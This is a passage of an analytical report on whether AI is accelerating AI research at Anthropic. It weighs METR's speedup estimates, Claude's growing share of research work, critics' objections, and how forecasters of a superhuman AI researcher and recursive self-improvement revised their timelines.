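Other estimates from earlier in 2026 are much lower. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code than people do, and some of that code may have little value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*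 also called a fourfold gain very unlikely at that point.

If Kwa and Cotra are both right, AI's help to researchers roughly quadrupled in about half a year. That is possible, because Kwa counted only coding and newer models have since come out, but it would be a remarkable jump. Self-reports are a poor way to confirm it. Kwa points out that in an earlier METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In METR's survey of AI users (2026), people reported working three times as fast but raising the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

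### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Any forecast from this trend depends on the curve used to extend it. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches about 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, passes 90% in February 2027.

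The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If Claude instantly did the 26% of work it leads and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Cotra's figure is right, most of the gain must come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

### What the benchmarks may miss

Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures in September, before METR's report. He describes a sequence of steps: delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and finally an intelligence explosion. Each step can happen without leading to the next.

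Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. Many teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but they ship only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. He expects the same in research, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people keeping the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to put into words. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. Researchers who all use the same few models may end up with similar ideas.

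METR's report is evidence about the middle of this chain. If it is right, AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic, even though people still run the process. That weakens the comparison with software engineering, where the benefits never clearly appeared. But METR measured progress mainly by benchmark scores, and Narayanan's paradox is that people can measure output long before they know whether it was worth having. The last two links are also uncertain. An AI that makes research twice as fast might not make the next doubling any easier.

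Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that benchmarks consist of much the same kind of task that companies use to train models by reinforcement learning, namely tasks with answers a computer can check. Fast gains on these benchmarks are real, but they don't show that models are getting better at the other things AI research requires. Salvaggio cites the agents in the shadow evaluations, which ran experiments competently but failed to recognise when to start over.

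This is a strong objection to treating AECI as a measure of research ability. It is weaker against METR's conclusion, which concerns only well-specified tasks and also draws on interviews and internal training data. Anthropic's benchmarks could understate progress as well as overstate it, because they are increasingly saturated.

Salvaggio also argues that copies of one model, working without new input, will converge on the same ideas, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. This argument, like the earlier ones about closed loops, applies poorly to Anthropic as long as people choose many of the questions and experiments bring in new information.

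### Lasting acceleration or a one-time gain

An average over one year can't show whether the faster pace will last. In the returns model, suppose AI multiplied research effort by 3.5 overnight and then never became more helpful. If effort otherwise tripled each year, software progress would average 1.9 times its old pace over the next twelve months. But by the end of that year the pace would be down to about 1.3 times the old one, and it would keep falling towards 1, because the easy discoveries would have come sooner and later ones would take more work.

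A new training method can have the same effect. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, the length of the tasks that models can complete had been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of computing budgets. Raising that share from 1% to 50% multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 50, but raising it from 50% to 100% only doubles it. METR has ruled out faster growth in total training compute, but the details of the non-AI factors in late 2025 are redacted and could include a shift like this.

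A company may also introduce a larger class of model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the trend afterwards. The unreleased models make this explanation much less plausible because their scores continue the faster climb. METR also found that these models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely.

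The year's doubling could be partly a one-time gain and partly a lasting one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data well. This is an anonymous forum comment based on a handful of models, but the point is sound.

### How forecasts have changed

METR's report surprised several professional AI forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made the biggest published revision. In August, even its most aggressive forecaster gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

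Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They roughly mean that a company would rather have only this AI than the best human researchers working without AI. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, while extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

The group's full model gives February 2027, but this is probably the least reliable of its dates. The researchers got it by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and few did. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. The scarcity of matches is also a reason to doubt the model, and the researchers are still looking for what went wrong.

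| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | How it relates to METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027; 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | The most aggressive of them had given a 50% chance of the first milestone before 2029 |
| Cotra | 6 November | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds and the trend simply continues | Calls it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years |
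| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | November | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027; plausibly near-full automation by the end of 2027 | Extends Anthropic's automation figures instead |
| Tom Davidson | 18 November | Full automation of AI research sooner than he expected; an explosion "could still go either way" | Strong update on the first, moderate on the second |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 24 November | Superintelligence by 2030 | Answers readers' objections to an earlier essay |
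| Arvind Narayanan | July | No laboratory milestone suddenly puts everyone out of work | Written before it |

The last two forecasts come from *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) and *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). The first four are not independent, because they all rely on evidence from Anthropic. Lifland's group, Cotra and Davidson use METR's estimate, and Todd uses data from the company. If Anthropic's progress turns out to have been unusual or temporary, all four forecasts could be wrong.

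Most of these dates also concern when AI will match human researchers, while takeoff speed depends on what happens afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, keeps the two apart by splitting the loop into three stages:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did, because labour seems to have grown a lot while the index gained only about two years' worth of progress.
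2. More labour increases total research effort. The evidence here has changed little. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme bottlenecks, but chips could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace.
3. More effort produces more capable AI. This looks slightly stronger, because some of the recent progress came more easily than expected.

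The second stage of Cotra's arithmetic is the most useful because it tests the low elasticity of 0.5 used earlier. At that elasticity, extra labour could never quite double research effort while computing power stayed fixed. If AI labour really has made software progress 2.5 times as fast, the elasticity must be higher, at least for now. The first stage bears on Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak, which relied on productivity gains of about two times or less. A tenfold gain would undercut that estimate, but the tenfold figure is itself inferred from METR's result.

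### What would tell the possibilities apart

The next year of data should be much more informative than the last. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that AECI is now rising by about 29 points a year, which implies that it rose by about 15 points a year before the acceleration.

| What to observe | Stall | One-time gain | Compounding growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI over the next year | Hardly rises | Rises by about 15 points | Rises by clearly more than 29 |
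| Researchers' output with each new model | Stops improving, or too little to matter | Stays at the new level | Grows by more with each model |
| Share of research that AI leads | May rise while progress slows | May rise without faster progress | Rises, and progress speeds up with it |
| Work needed for the next equal gain | Grows much faster than AI's help | Outgrows AI's help until the old pace returns | Grows more slowly than AI's help |

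A second year at 29 points would be the hardest result to interpret. Because research keeps getting harder, AI would have to keep becoming more useful to hold the doubled pace, which would rule out a simple one-time gain. But the result would not show compounding either, since the extra help would only offset the added difficulty.

Several things could make these signs misleading. Saturated benchmarks would make compounding growth look like a stall, so evaluators need harder tests, such as more shadow evaluations. Money from Anthropic's share sale could buy more chips and speed up progress even if the software loop were no stronger, so evaluators also need to record computing power and hiring alongside the scores. A deliberate slowdown by the companies would lower the pace regardless of the loop's strength, and Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume that none happens. Evaluators also need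 the dates when staff first use each model, because a company could speed up for months before the public sees a new release.
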